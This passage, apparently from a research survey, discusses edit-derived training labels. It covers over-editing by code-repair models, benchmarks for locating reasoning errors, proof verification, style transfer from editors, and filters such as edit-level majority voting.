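| Kimi K2.6 | 43.4 | 45.7 | 62.3 |

Opus 4.7 is a better choice of editor than GPT-5.5 for edit-derived labels, even though GPT-5.5 has a higher pass rate. Of the lines Opus edited, 22 per cent were unneeded, compared with 39 per cent for GPT-5.5.

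The benchmark's prompts ask for minimal edits. In a separate test on single-line bugs, removing that request lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision by 40 points and left GPT-5.1-Codex's below 20 per cent. Letting models revise their repairs, with or without test results, raised the pass rate but not the precision. This is unsurprising, because test results can give a model a reason to change more code but not to change less.

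### Finding a mistake and repairing it

An editor can produce a correct answer by solving the problem again, without looking for the mistake. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) therefore tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. Their dataset contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, with labels for the first mistake. GPT-4 did best of five models, but it correctly located the first mistake, or reported that there was none, in only 52.9 per cent of cases. Locating the mistake was not an ambiguous task, since annotators without special expertise agreed closely on the four sets of problems that people labelled (Krippendorff's α of at least 0.979).

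Tyen and colleagues then had the model PaLM 2 rewrite its own solutions from a given step onward. In a task about tracking objects as people swap them, rewriting from the true mistake corrected 43.9 per cent of the wrong answers, while rewriting from a random step still corrected 20.4 per cent. These solutions had about five steps, so a random choice would hit the true mistake roughly one time in six, which accounts for only about 7 of the 20 percentage points.

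The other repairs must have started somewhere other than the mistake. If the model restarts before the mistake, it replaces the mistake and everything after it, and the new answer can be right. A diff would then show the first change at a correct step.

A program can have several equally small repairs. Suppose one line computes an end position that is one too low, and the next line uses it. An editor can add 1 on either line and pass every test, but the diff marks only the line the editor changed. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* inspects passing programs in which the metric had missed at least one repair. In 20 per cent of them, a bug had more than one minimal fix. In another 70 per cent, the program was correct, but the model had rewritten so much that the metric couldn't match the changes to the bugs.

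ProcessBench became a common test of whether a model can find the first wrong step. As *NCV* (2025) describes it, the benchmark has 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, and several experts marked the first error in each faulty one. Such tests stop at the first error because later steps build on it, which makes it hard to decide whether they are wrong in themselves, as *LSR-Ben* (2026) explains. If a model locates the error in a share $a$ of the faulty solutions and accepts a share $c$ of the correct ones, its score is

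$$F_1=\frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low score at locating errors for a model trained on automatically generated step labels. A model that never reports an error scores zero. The best result in the comparison came from a model trained on large amounts of step-by-step supervision. Marks on individual steps evidently still contain information for locating errors that is hard to infer in other ways.

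*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides harder material, with 1,860 steps from solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human annotators judged 42 per cent of the steps to be wrong. The errors tended to appear after a few correct steps, so if an editor rewrote such a solution from its first line, the diff would mark several correct steps as changed.

Recent models are good at judging whole proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on sound and flawed proofs, from 76.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models do worse when they must also explain their verdicts. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.99 and GPT-5 scored 0.95 when they only had to say whether a proof was correct. Their scores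 fell to 0.74 and 0.77 when they also had to justify each step of the correct proofs, and to 0.71 and 0.69 when they also had to show where and how the incorrect ones failed. Most of the loss came from explaining sound steps in detail, so the test doesn't show that finding errors is the main weakness.

A model that writes better doesn't necessarily edit better. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares the mistakes that GPT-5.5 and a smaller model make in their own proofs with the mistakes they miss when checking others' proofs. It concludes that a model that avoids a kind of error when writing may still miss it when checking.

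The editors for FIGA and RLMEC had a reference solution, but language models can miss errors even with one. *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* (2025) reports this result for mathematics problems. In Han and colleagues' test, which also provided a reference solution, the leading model usually came within a sentence of the error, but a miss of one sentence still puts a token-level penalty on the wrong words.

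### Does the editor's style pass to the trained model?

None of the works cited here directly tests whether a model trained on another model's edits picks up that editor's phrasing. Guo and colleagues write that their revisions preserve Alpaca's linguistic style, but they don't measure style before and after training. It would also be hard to tell whose style the model had picked up, because the prompts required ChatGPT to take new content from the existing answers, so some of the inserted phrasing belongs to whoever wrote those. Yao and colleagues' counts of the words clinicians added come closest to a test, but those words could be corrections or matters of taste.

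A model can certainly learn one editing habit, the size of its edits. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to repair broken functions by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$r=\begin{cases}0.1-E & \text{if the repair passes the tests}\\-0.2 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

A passing repair with an excess of 0.05 receives 0.05, and one with an excess of 0.35 receives −0.25, which is less than a failed repair receives. The average excess was 0.050 on kinds of bugs absent from training, compared with 0.189 when the reward depended only on correctness. The trained model also made smaller edits to Java programs, although it was trained only on Python. Training only a small set of added parameters worked almost as well. Zhu and colleagues infer that minimal editing is a stylistic preference and not a new coding skill.

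If a model learns restraint this easily, it may also learn to add unneeded checks from an editor that adds them everywhere. This is only a plausible guess, because the experiment explicitly rewarded small edits and didn't ask the model to imitate anyone. To test it directly, a researcher could have two models with different editing habits correct the same broken functions, train one copy of a third model on each set of corrections, and count the unneeded checks each copy adds to new programs. For prose, the researcher could count the phrases that each editor tends to insert into faultless text.

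### Filters for a model's edits

The simplest filter asks the same model for several corrections and keeps only the edits that recur. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, sampled eight corrections of each sentence and chose the required number of votes on separate development data. They expected grammatical repairs to recur more often than rewrites for fluency, which can take many forms. The first dataset below, CWEB-G, contains few errors, so over-correction is especially common there:

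| Model and dataset | Votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, CWEB-G, single correction | – | 19.8 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CWEB-G, voting | 8 of 8 | 37.9 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, BEA-2019, single correction | – | 54.8 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, BEA-2019, voting | 7 of 8 | 73.8 | 53.7 |

For every 100 errors in the first dataset, Llama's single corrections contained about 249 edits that weren't in the reference. Unanimous voting keeps only the edits that appear in all eight of the model's corrections. It reduced that number to 54, but it also reduced the number of errors repaired from 62 to 33. More than 60 per cent of the remaining edits were still absent from the reference. Voting removes changes the model makes by chance but keeps those it makes consistently, as it does with human editors who share the same preferences. Goto and colleagues use voting to produce better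 corrections and don't train another model on the filtered edits.

Zhu and colleagues generated eight repairs for each broken function and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the three smallest that passed the tests. On new kinds of bugs, the average excess was 0.107. They also tried DPO, with the smallest passing repair as the preferred response and the largest as the rejected one, and the average excess was 0.092. They didn't train a model on randomly chosen passing repairs, so neither result isolates the benefit of the selection. Fine-tuning lowered the model's score on general coding problems by 6.9 points and DPO lowered it by 4.6, whereas reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

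A stricter filter would check which parts of a correction are needed. The scoring procedure in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* does this for code. For each bug, it searches the model's edited lines for the smallest set that still makes the program pass its tests. A developer could label only those lines as changed, though the benchmark uses the search for evaluation, not training. Checking lines one at a time would miss changes that work only together. For example, if an editor renames a variable on two lines, either change alone breaks the program. Checking every combination soon requires many test runs, since ten edited lines have 1,024 subsets.

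Prose has no test suite, so a person or another model would have to judge each partial correction. None of the works cited here tests such a filter on text. It would work well on the answer about the Earth's crust. Changing only the first "iron" to "aluminum" removes the false statement, while changing only the third sentence leaves it in place and makes the paragraph incoherent. The filter would therefore keep the BAD label on the real error and remove it from the knock-on changes. It could still reject a good correction if two edits depend on each other. For example, if two numbers are swapped, correcting only one leaves the same number in both places, and a judge might see no improvement from either edit alone.
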